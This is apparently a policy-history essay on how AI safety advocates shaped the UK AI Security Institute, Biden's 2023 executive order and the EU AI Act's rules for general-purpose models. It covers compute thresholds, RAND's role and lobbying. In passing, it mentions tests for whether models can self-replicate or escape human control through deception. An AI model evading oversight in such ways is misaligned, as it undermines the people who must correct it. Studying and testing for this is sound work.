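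The release of ChatGPT was therefore not enough to make a country set up a testing body within a year. Britain differed from the countries that waited in several ways. Google DeepMind was based in London. Sunak liked technology, led an unpopular party and faced an election by January 2025. ITPro Today described his AI policy as an attempt to recover influence after Brexit. Britain also had an unusual concentration of safety organisations in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

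Comparing countries cannot separate these causes, but the American case helps a little. The United States had more AI companies than Britain and at least as many well-funded advocates, yet its institute had about a tenth of the British budget. Advocacy does not explain that difference. A British prime minister can usually commit £100 million to a project he cares about, while an American president needs Congress to provide the money.

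Without advocates from January 2023 onward, Britain would probably have had a public body able to test frontier models by the end of 2024. The funding came before most of the campaigning, the companies had their own access to Sunak, and a testing body let him act without legislating. The main doubt is about the weeks between April and June 2023, when the taskforce shifted its focus from national capability to safety. Advocates were most visible then, and the public record does not show who argued for the change inside government.

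Researchers from the safety organisations probably affected the timing by a matter of months. Sunak's summit set the deadline, but without them the taskforce would have had less to demonstrate at Bletchley and might have started testing later.

The advocates' influence is clearest in the content of the testing. Officials recruited from places such as universities, GCHQ and cybersecurity firms, but a team drawn only from there would probably have tested for hacking and weapons. Groups such as ARC Evals specialised in testing whether a model could copy itself or escape human control, and few people outside the safety community and the AI companies were doing this.

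Much of the advocates' influence abroad also depends on their influence in Britain. If they led Britain to set up its institute sooner, they indirectly helped the institutes that copied it to appear sooner too, though governments with their own reasons to copy Britain might otherwise have copied the United States.

### How the institute lasted

The institute looked as vulnerable as Project Impact, the American disaster programme, because no law had established it and Sunak lost office in July 2024. Labour kept it. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that Labour had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but pulled its AI bill at the last minute from the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans.

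On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa argues that Britain was following American priorities and that the institute now works only on security risks, meaning threats from malicious actors. She notes that it removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material. She is right that the remit narrowed, but it still covers more than security. The institute lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they can evade human control and how they influence people's views. It dropped bias from its remit, which mattered more to civil rights groups, and kept the risks that the safety organisations cared about most.

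The institute has also grown. The department had one researcher in June 2023 and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart expected about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

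The institute's usefulness to ministers explains this better than continued campaigning does. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) argues that early access to models gives Britain security benefits and diplomatic influence, and notes that the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. Cavanaugh was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so he is not a neutral judge, but Conservative and Labour governments have both funded the institute. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the third prime minister to oversee it, called for a global agreement on AI. The Straits Times' article on his call, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), also reported the institute's warning that current safety methods had "significant limitations".

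The institute has not gained the legal powers its leaders hoped for. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, but in May 2026 it still had no regulatory power. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough, in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair the government's research agency.

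## Biden's executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order directs federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them. It cannot create a licensing system that no law authorizes, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the others cover innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. The order's main parts had different origins, so some could have existed without AI safety advocates even if others could not.

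| Part of the order | Example of what it required | What existed before |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models | NIST's voluntary risk framework, January 2023 |
| Reporting | Companies training the largest models to report to the Commerce Department | The companies' voluntary commitments, July 2023 |
| Biological risk | Federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders | Government guidance for DNA suppliers |
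| Civil rights | The housing department to examine AI screening of tenants | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 |
| Workers | White House economists to report on AI's effects on jobs | – |
| Federal use | Agencies to hire AI specialists and manage the risks of their own systems | Trump's order on agencies' use of AI, December 2020 |

### Civil rights, workers, privacy and federal use

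The civil rights and privacy provisions grew out of the Blueprint. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, said the order made much of the Blueprint's vision more concrete, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event held by the think tank CSIS.

Advocates had campaigned for these provisions. One was Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit with ties to the technology industry. In the late summer of 2023 she said that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on biased algorithms while generative AI drew attention away from them. She was "thrilled" with the order after Biden signed it, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work.

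Groups like hers campaign mainly on discrimination and privacy, so they would still have existed in a world without AI safety advocates. They might even have got a little more from the order, because they would have had less competition for officials' time.

The labour provisions suited a president with close ties to trade unions. Biden had little choice about addressing federal use of AI, since a law of December 2020 already required the White House budget office to issue guidance to agencies. Most of the order's text can therefore be explained without AI safety advocacy.

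### What companies had to report

The reporting duty in section 4.2 came closest to what AI safety advocates wanted. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such threats were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

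Companies developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour

Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

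Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The government would therefore learn of any site that could train a covered model in about a month or less.

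No existing model was known to exceed the main threshold of 10^26 operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, less than a quarter of that threshold. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no company had officially reported a model above 10^26 as of July 2024, though researchers estimated that one biological model had passed the lower threshold. Companies still had to report planned training, so the duty could apply before any model exceeded the threshold.

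Biden took the authority for this from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. That choice limited the order, which did not require companies to run safety tests or let the government stop a release. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that the order still put strong pressure on companies to test, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

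### From the May meeting to the October signing

Accounts of how the White House became interested in AI mostly begin with ChatGPT. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show the president what AI could do. The journalist Steven Levy (2024) writes in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that the order came about because ChatGPT had stunned the world.

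By Reed's account, he met the advocate Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology that spring. Reed had helped to set up the non-profit in 2018. They told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that new tools would soon copy a voice from three seconds of speech and exploit holes in computer code. Reed told Politico Magazine that the meeting hardened his view of generative AI.

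Reed was already receptive, however. He had distrusted the large technology companies for years, had helped write California's privacy law in 2018, and had put AI on a list of technology policy problems that he gave a colleague in early 2021. Congress had failed to pass a privacy bill in 2022, and the profile suggests that this shifted technology policy towards the White House, which could act without Congress.

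On 4 May the White House brought in the heads of OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic. Officials told them to return in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a list of promises, which seven companies signed on 21 July and eight more signed in September.

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect model weights, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises on testing covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. The companies agreed to test for risks involving biological weapons, hacking, the use of tools to affect the outside world, and a model's ability to copy itself.

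The tests listed in section 4.2 cover almost the same subjects. Until NIST issued guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools "to influence real or virtual events" and self-replication. This part of the order therefore came largely from a text the companies had already accepted. Advocates may have influenced that text, since ARC Evals had already been testing for self-replication, but any influence they had on the order would have passed through the companies and Reed's office.

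The White House said in July that it was drafting an order. Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings over the following months. At one, members tried ChatGPT, and somebody asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. In October Biden told the cabinet that AI would affect the work of every department.

Reed told the Associated Press that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had seen fake images of himself and his dog, according to Fortune (2023). Biden's final review of the order was planned for 30 minutes and took 70. Another Fortune (2023) article reports that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Biden watched at Camp David, helped inspire him to sign. Reed said only that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. The film opened just nine days before the White House announced the July commitments and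 said an order was coming, so it can hardly be the reason for the order.

*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who say that Barack Obama also helped to draft the policy. The order has so many claimed sources that participants' memories are a poor way to divide the credit.

Extinction is largely missing from these accounts. Reed said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do", and that voice cloning kept him up at night. An order based only on these concerns would have dealt with fraud, fake content and perhaps weapons, but it would not obviously have included a rule based on the number of computing operations used to train a model.

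### RAND's part in the drafting

The RAND Corporation is a non-profit research organisation that has advised the American government on security since the 1940s. Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET and the Biden White House, has led it since 2022. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave $10 million for work on biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

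In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. In a letter to Matheny, the Republican senator Ted Cruz recounted Politico's findings that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

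RAND did not deny taking part. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND existed to conduct "research and analysis on critical topics of the day" and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). By Cruz's account, a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Supplying recommendations is a smaller role than supplying drafts, and only the drafts could show which description is right. But RAND presents itself as nonpartisan and has little to gain from admitting that it helped write a president's order, so its admission is good evidence that it contributed.

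Cruz went further and wrote that the order captured all six proposals that a RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist who had also worked in Biden's White House. He made the proposals on 19 September in his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Section 4 of the order supports only part of Cruz's claim.

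| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who their customers are | Owners report larger clusters; customer checks planned only for foreign users |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure | Developers report what security they have |
| Independent assessors review these models and can hold back a release | Developers report their own test results |
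| A legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check their customers | Officials write standards to encourage suppliers to do so |
| Suppliers must screen the DNA itself for dangerous sequences | Federally funded scientists buy from suppliers that follow the standards |

Five of the six subjects appear in the order, each in a weaker form. If RAND wrote the first draft, either someone later weakened it or someone had already told RAND what the president could lawfully require.

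### Where the compute threshold came from

The claim that advocates supplied the compute threshold passes its hoop test, because Matheny proposed one first. In his testimony of 8 March 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested that the government consider tracking where the computers used for AI go and what people do with them. He testified two months before the White House met the company leaders and a month before Open Philanthropy's first grant of the year to RAND. That grant therefore cannot have funded the original idea, though it may have paid for people to develop it.

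The closest match to the order is Matheny's (2023) testimony of 22 June, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which asked Congress to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. It suggested thresholds of 1,000 chips for clusters, 10^26 operations for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. Four months later, the order required reports on clusters, training and the possession of model weights, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

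The number 10^26 was a fairly natural choice, although *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls it arbitrary. The July commitments applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, and an official converting that into a power of ten would have found 10^25 too low and moved up to 10^26. The match is therefore less telling than it would be if the number were arbitrary, since two people rarely pick the same arbitrary number by chance.

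Suppose, with invented figures, that the order had a 90% chance of using a threshold of 10^26 operations if the threshold came from RAND, and a 30% chance if officials chose one independently. An investigator who initially put the probability that it came from RAND at 50% should raise it to 75% after seeing the 10^26 figure. Politico's report of written drafts for the same section justifies a still higher estimate.

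Other numbers in section 4.2 do not come from the testimony. The best chips of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the order's cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 of them, a hundred times Matheny's figure and ten times Alstott's. The order also set a separate threshold for biological models, which neither man mentioned. RAND may have suggested these changes privately, but they could equally have come from officials or companies.

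The idea of compute reporting was also older than June 2023, since the Cambridge academics had suggested something like it to the European Commission in 2021. No AI company or civil rights group seems to have made a comparable proposal before Matheny did.

### The Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had already described a wider network in October 2023. The article concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

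Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) treated the network of fellows as a way to influence officials quietly from the inside.

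Those named disputed this. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or assign them to offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy.

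The placement of fellows in government does not explain the order very well. The fellows Politico identified in Congress had no formal part in an executive order, and Congress did not pass Blumenthal's licensing plan. Fellows in the agencies could have commented on drafts or helped carry out the order, but Politico did not trace any provision to them. A person's presence is evidence of influence only if there is also a document or decision that would otherwise have been different. RAND's drafts come much closer to that standard than Horizon's list of placements.

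Funders outside the safety movement also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid people in the White House science office. The federal government had too few technical experts of its own, and other funders would probably have provided some if Open Philanthropy had not.

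### Whether Matheny and Buchanan were advocates

Matheny left government in mid-2022, before he proposed the threshold. In 2023 RAND fit the definition of an advocate reasonably well, since it was asking Congress for AI safety rules with the help of a funder that wanted them. RAND would object that no funder may influence its conclusions and that it runs research centres for the government. Critics see RAND as closer to the AI companies, because in September 2023 Matheny joined a trust that oversees Anthropic. But Alstott was promoting licences for advanced AI in April, and one of Anthropic's founders publicly opposed licensing in June, so RAND was not simply passing on Anthropic's wishes.

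Buchanan is harder to classify. He too had worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and Matheny brought him into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

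It makes more sense to count Buchanan as an official, since taxpayers ultimately paid him and the president's staff directed him. He would therefore still be in the White House in a baseline that removes advocates from January 2023 onward. He also already believed that computing power was central to AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls arriving in 2021 with a small group convinced of this. He credits the release of GPT-3 and 2020 research by Dario Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, which showed how predictably models improve with more computation.

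Even without drafts from RAND, Buchanan's team could plausibly have written a reporting requirement itself. Buchanan understood compute thresholds, had worked on the chip controls, and says that Reed and the president always supported his group.

If the advocates had given no money from 2019 onward, more would have changed, because CSET would not have existed in the same form. But Buchanan had been writing about AI policy at Harvard before CSET opened, so he might have reached the White House anyway.

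### What Biden would have signed anyway

Biden would almost certainly have signed an order on AI in 2023 or early 2024 without the safety organisations. He and Reed wanted one, Congress was not going to legislate soon, and the Blueprint had given his administration principles but no means of enforcing them. *What’s in Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) identifies the order's immediate forerunners as the voluntary commitments and two documents that owed little to ChatGPT, the Blueprint and NIST's framework.

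Advocates also had little influence on the order's date. The White House had obtained its voluntary commitments by July and had a summit to attend on 1 November. Drafts from RAND may have saved officials a few weeks, but Biden probably would not have postponed the whole order because one section was missing.

Even without RAND, Biden would probably have asked companies for their test results in the order, because they had already agreed to test their models and share information about risks. Other governments were also moving towards testing. The G7 group of rich democracies began talks on advanced AI in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for companies on the day Biden signed the order. The code includes tests for weapons, hacking and self-replication risks, but no compute threshold or compulsory reports. It shows that seven governments could agree on testing without a threshold,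 but it is not independent evidence of what Washington would have done, because American officials helped to write it.

RAND probably made the most difference to the threshold and the duty to report clusters. The companies had not promised to disclose their computing power, and the Blueprint does not mention it. Buchanan's team might have added both provisions anyway, so the chance that these provisions depended on RAND is perhaps a little better than even. The rules on synthetic DNA are also close to what Alstott proposed, but RAND's contribution there is less certain because the government already had guidance on the subject.

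### The argument over using an executive order

People in the AI safety movement disagree about whether helping with the order was wise. Critics argue that by working through the Biden administration, advocates tied a fairly neutral subject to one party and gave Republicans a reason to oppose it. These critics would have insisted on supporters from both parties for any proposal, or prepared bills for Congress to take up in a crisis. They think the order achieved too little to justify making the subject partisan, since a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway.

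Defenders of the order answer that few people expected Congress to act soon. They think the order made safety testing more prominent, made it respectable to regulate training as well as finished products, and gave companies a reason to fix problems they would otherwise have to report. Some also think Republicans opposed the order mainly because Biden had issued it, and that their opposition would fade on particular issues.

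Cruz's letter contains evidence for both sides. He used RAND's funding and its links to Anthropic against the order, which he could not have done if RAND had not been involved. But the letter is mainly about censorship. In it, he accuses the administration of wanting to spy on Americans and control their speech, and calls NIST's safety standards "woke". Biden's order would have drawn those attacks even without a compute threshold.

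If Biden was going to sign an order anyway, advocates could not have kept AI policy out of party politics by refusing to help. They could only have avoided being associated with the order, and section 4 would probably have been weaker. Advocates had also approached Congress. Alstott said in April 2023 that he had shared his licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. After he testified in September, the Republican senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

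## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council's version of the AI Act already contained duties for developers of general-purpose AI, but none would apply until the Commission had written detailed rules. The law that came into force in August 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models that puts duties directly on their developers, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Parliament and the member states negotiated that chapter in the year after ChatGPT's release, and in November 2023 they came close to having no binding rules for the models.

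### How the rules changed during 2023

In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT, which could write complex texts without human oversight, as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would burden many harmless activities. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that by June Parliament had dropped the blanket classification and voted for separate rules on foundation models. Developers would have to show the authorities how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generated content would also have to tell people that the content came from AI and summarise any copyrighted training data.

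In October 2023, Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of the year, proposed a three-tier plan that singled out the most capable models, which Parliament had not done. According to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), one tier covered "very capable" foundation models, which independent auditors would have checked regularly.

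The negotiators had nearly agreed on tiers when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models. Talks broke down on 10 November, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). In a joint paper, the three governments instead supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as reported in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). After about 36 hours of talks, Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December.

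| Proposal | Duties for developers in general | Extra duties for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Deal with foreseeable risks; label AI content and summarise copyrighted data if the model generates content | None |
| Spain, October 2023 | Transparency | Outside audits and a plan for reducing risks |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Publish data sheets under a code of conduct | None |
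| Final deal, December 2023 | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack |

Under the final law, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This is a total for the whole training run, although Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, gives it as operations per second. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and experts believed that GPT-4 was the only model above it at the time. The Commission can also designate other models, for example because they have at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

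### What the negotiators say about ChatGPT

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal, has given the strongest testimony that the release of ChatGPT led to these rules. He says in TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act* that without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed".

Tudorache said something similar at the time. In an Associated Press story from May 2023, carried by Courthouse News, he recalled that some lawmakers had doubted they needed rules for such systems until ChatGPT "exploded." According to Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), he also said that in the autumn of 2022 the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. He spoke too soon afterward for hindsight to have distorted his account much, but he had a reason to stress the change because he wanted governments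 to reconsider their position.

Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, credits advocates with spotting the gap first, but he too says that the urgency ChatGPT created shaped Parliament's text of June 2023. He and Mazzini therefore disagree less than they seem to. The duties the Council proposed in 2022 suggest that the EU would have adopted some rule even without ChatGPT, but they don't show that it would have adopted a chapter on the models themselves.

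Mazzini also blames the atmosphere of 2023 for the quality of the law. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises an interview in which he said that ChatGPT's arrival created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios", and that the pause letter added to the alarm. Lawmakers added a section on general-purpose AI to a nearly finished bill because their terms were about to expire and they wanted to show voters that they had acted.

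Other evidence supports the claim that time was short. Parliamentary elections were due in June 2024, and *Europe was set to lead the world on AI regulation* (Chan, 2023) reported on the eve of the December talks that a delay into the new year could change the bill's direction. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (Samila, 2024), Mazzini told Samila that the negotiators had to decide "very quickly" how to distinguish models that posed systemic risk from the rest.

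The evidence that apocalyptic alarm shaped the rules is more mixed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in a speech to Parliament in September 2023. But Parliament had already voted for its rules in June, and the risks it listed were mostly ones that had concerned European lawmakers since 2021. If fear of catastrophe changed the law, it more likely did so through the stricter tier that Spain proposed in October. Mazzini has also become a critic of the Act and doubts that AI should have its own law, which gives him a reason to describe the additions as panic.

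### How much access the companies had

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings on AI that members of Parliament and senior Commission officials declared. The 78% figure for the whole of 2023 comes from the group's later investigation.

| Officials | Period | Meetings on AI | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | 2019 to 2022 | – | 56% | 13% |
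| Members of Parliament | 2023, to 12 October | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, to autumn | 97 | 87% | 12% |
| Senior Commission officials | All of 2023 | – | 78% | – |

The two figures for the Commission are hard to reconcile. Industry had 84 of the 97 meetings by autumn, so its share could have fallen to 78% by the end of the year only if officials held at least eleven more meetings, none of them with a company. That is possible but unlikely during the final negotiations, so the group probably changed what it counted. Either way, companies had far more access than campaigners of any kind. Google alone reported ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, compared with twelve for all civil society groups combined.

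Meeting with members of the European Parliament did not guarantee that companies got the rules they wanted. Members declared 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month of the period. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Three months later Parliament voted for binding duties that the companies opposed, though it had dropped the proposal to treat every general-purpose AI system as high-risk.

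OpenAI's behaviour in Brussels makes it hard to believe that company leaders' warnings produced the rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her that it was doing all it could for safety and asked for "flexibility". In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for licensing. That same month, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European rules but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat. The companies' public warnings may still have frightened European politicians, but the companies' lobbyists asked for lighter duties. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that suggested new wording for dozens of provisions.

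Two European start-ups seem to have achieved more than the American companies. Mistral, a French company founded in April 2023, had only 22 employees, but its adviser and main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister with access to President Emmanuel Macron. Germany's Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, some with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Aleph Alpha insisted that the EU should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, and the German government adopted this argument.

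An undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion through process tracing. It finds that European lawmakers resisted the American companies until June 2023 and made large concessions only after local firms became involved. It attributes the local firms' success to their direct access to governments, their credibility and their agreement with the EU's wish for technological independence.

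France's change of position supports this explanation. France proposed direct duties for developers in 2022, before it had Mistral to protect, and O, then a minister, called for more regulation that year. Excitement about ChatGPT later helped European AI companies raise large sums. In April 2023, an internal German memo advised the economy ministry to make itself visible in the field because of the media coverage. ChatGPT's release therefore persuaded Parliament to regulate the models, but it also gave the French and German governments a reason not to regulate them.

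### Whether advocates saved the rules in November

France, Germany and Italy needed one more country to block the law. A Council majority requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three have about 47% of the population, enough to keep the others below 65%, but a blocking minority must include at least four countries.

The Future of Life Institute responded with a campaign called #SaveTheEUAIAct. It published opinion pieces and promoted a poll by YouGov and the campaign group ControlAI. On 21 November it released *Miles Apart* (2023), a comparison of the competing proposals, and concluded that the three governments' paper demanded even less than Biden's executive order. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, argued publicly with O, saying that former ministers should not lobby on issues they had handled in office, according to Fortune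 (2023).

In *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, ControlAI has since listed the defeat of the exemption among its achievements, but it offers no evidence that its work changed anyone's mind.

The campaign probably doesn't deserve much of the credit, because Parliament's negotiators had walked out of the talks on 10 November, before most of this activity began. Voss, who had opposed the stricter proposal in March, also rejected the three governments' plan, writing that "we cannot accept" it. The Commission and the Spanish presidency wanted tiers too.

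Advocates also had many allies whose reasons had nothing to do with catastrophe:

- The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, with 45,000 member businesses, wanted rules for foundation models, because its members would otherwise have to answer for the faults of systems they had bought.
- Writers, musicians and other creative workers wanted to know whether companies had trained models on their work.
- AI4People, a European ethics initiative, sent a protest on 26 November to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy.
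- The AI Now Institute and other researchers critical of the technology companies had argued that the law must cover general-purpose AI, with more than 50 signatories.
- AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, demanded rules for general-purpose AI while rejecting the pause letter and calling talk of human extinction a distraction.

These groups would still have been there without AI safety advocates. Given their presence and Parliament's refusal, any deal in December would very likely still have included binding duties for all developers. But without the safety groups, the three governments might have won over a fourth, or Parliament might have conceded more to get a deal before the elections. Private letters to smaller governments would be better evidence of the advocates' influence than their public campaign, since those governments could have decided whether the law passed.

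### Where the stricter tier came from

Of the EU's rules, the tier for systemic risk most resembles what safety advocates wanted. The TVBS News article links it to the pause letter and to Biden's order. The order cannot have inspired the tier itself, because Microsoft referred to Spain's plan for it in a position paper on 13 October 2023 and the press reported the plan on 17 October, before Biden signed the order on 30 October.

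The order did influence how the EU defined the tier. Mazzini told Samila that the order's emphasis on computing operations "played a key role in our thinking". Negotiators had other options. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, proposed basing the stricter tier on a model's demonstrated effect on society, measured for example by how many people used it or how many applications were built on it.

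Advocates may therefore have helped shape a European rule through American policy. RAND had proposed a compute threshold to Congress before the White House adopted one. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 55% chance that the American threshold depended on RAND, and a 60% chance that the European threshold depended on the American one. The chance that the European threshold depended on RAND by this route would then be 33%. Whatever the actual figures, this chance must be lower than the chance for the American threshold, because both links have to hold.

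Officials could have thought of a separate tier without advocates, because the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already required online platforms with more than 45 million European users to assess "systemic risks" and submit to independent audits. Spain's plan for very capable models contained similar requirements.

A narrow tier also suited the companies. In September 2023 Google asked for rules on only the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted duties limited to the most capable models too. Neither company wanted heavy duties on its own models, and Google asked negotiators to reject the stricter tier when it learned of the plan. But a high threshold kept their smaller models out of that tier, along with all of Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

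Without safety advocates from 2023 onward, the EU would probably still have adopted a stricter tier, but it might well have defined that tier by number of users instead of computation and focused it on disinformation and discrimination. Advocates probably had little effect on when the Act was adopted. The elections set the deadline, and the dispute over general-purpose AI, if anything, delayed the rest of the Act.

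### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms, so the negotiators left much of the content to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies can follow the code to demonstrate compliance. Nearly a thousand interested parties took part in the drafting, according to Uuk, and independent experts led the work. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped found the British institute, was one of its vice-chairs, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another group.

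The process gave people from the safety community far more direct influence over the wording than they had in 2023. It also gave opponents another chance. In March 2025, lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared that the Commission would dilute the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

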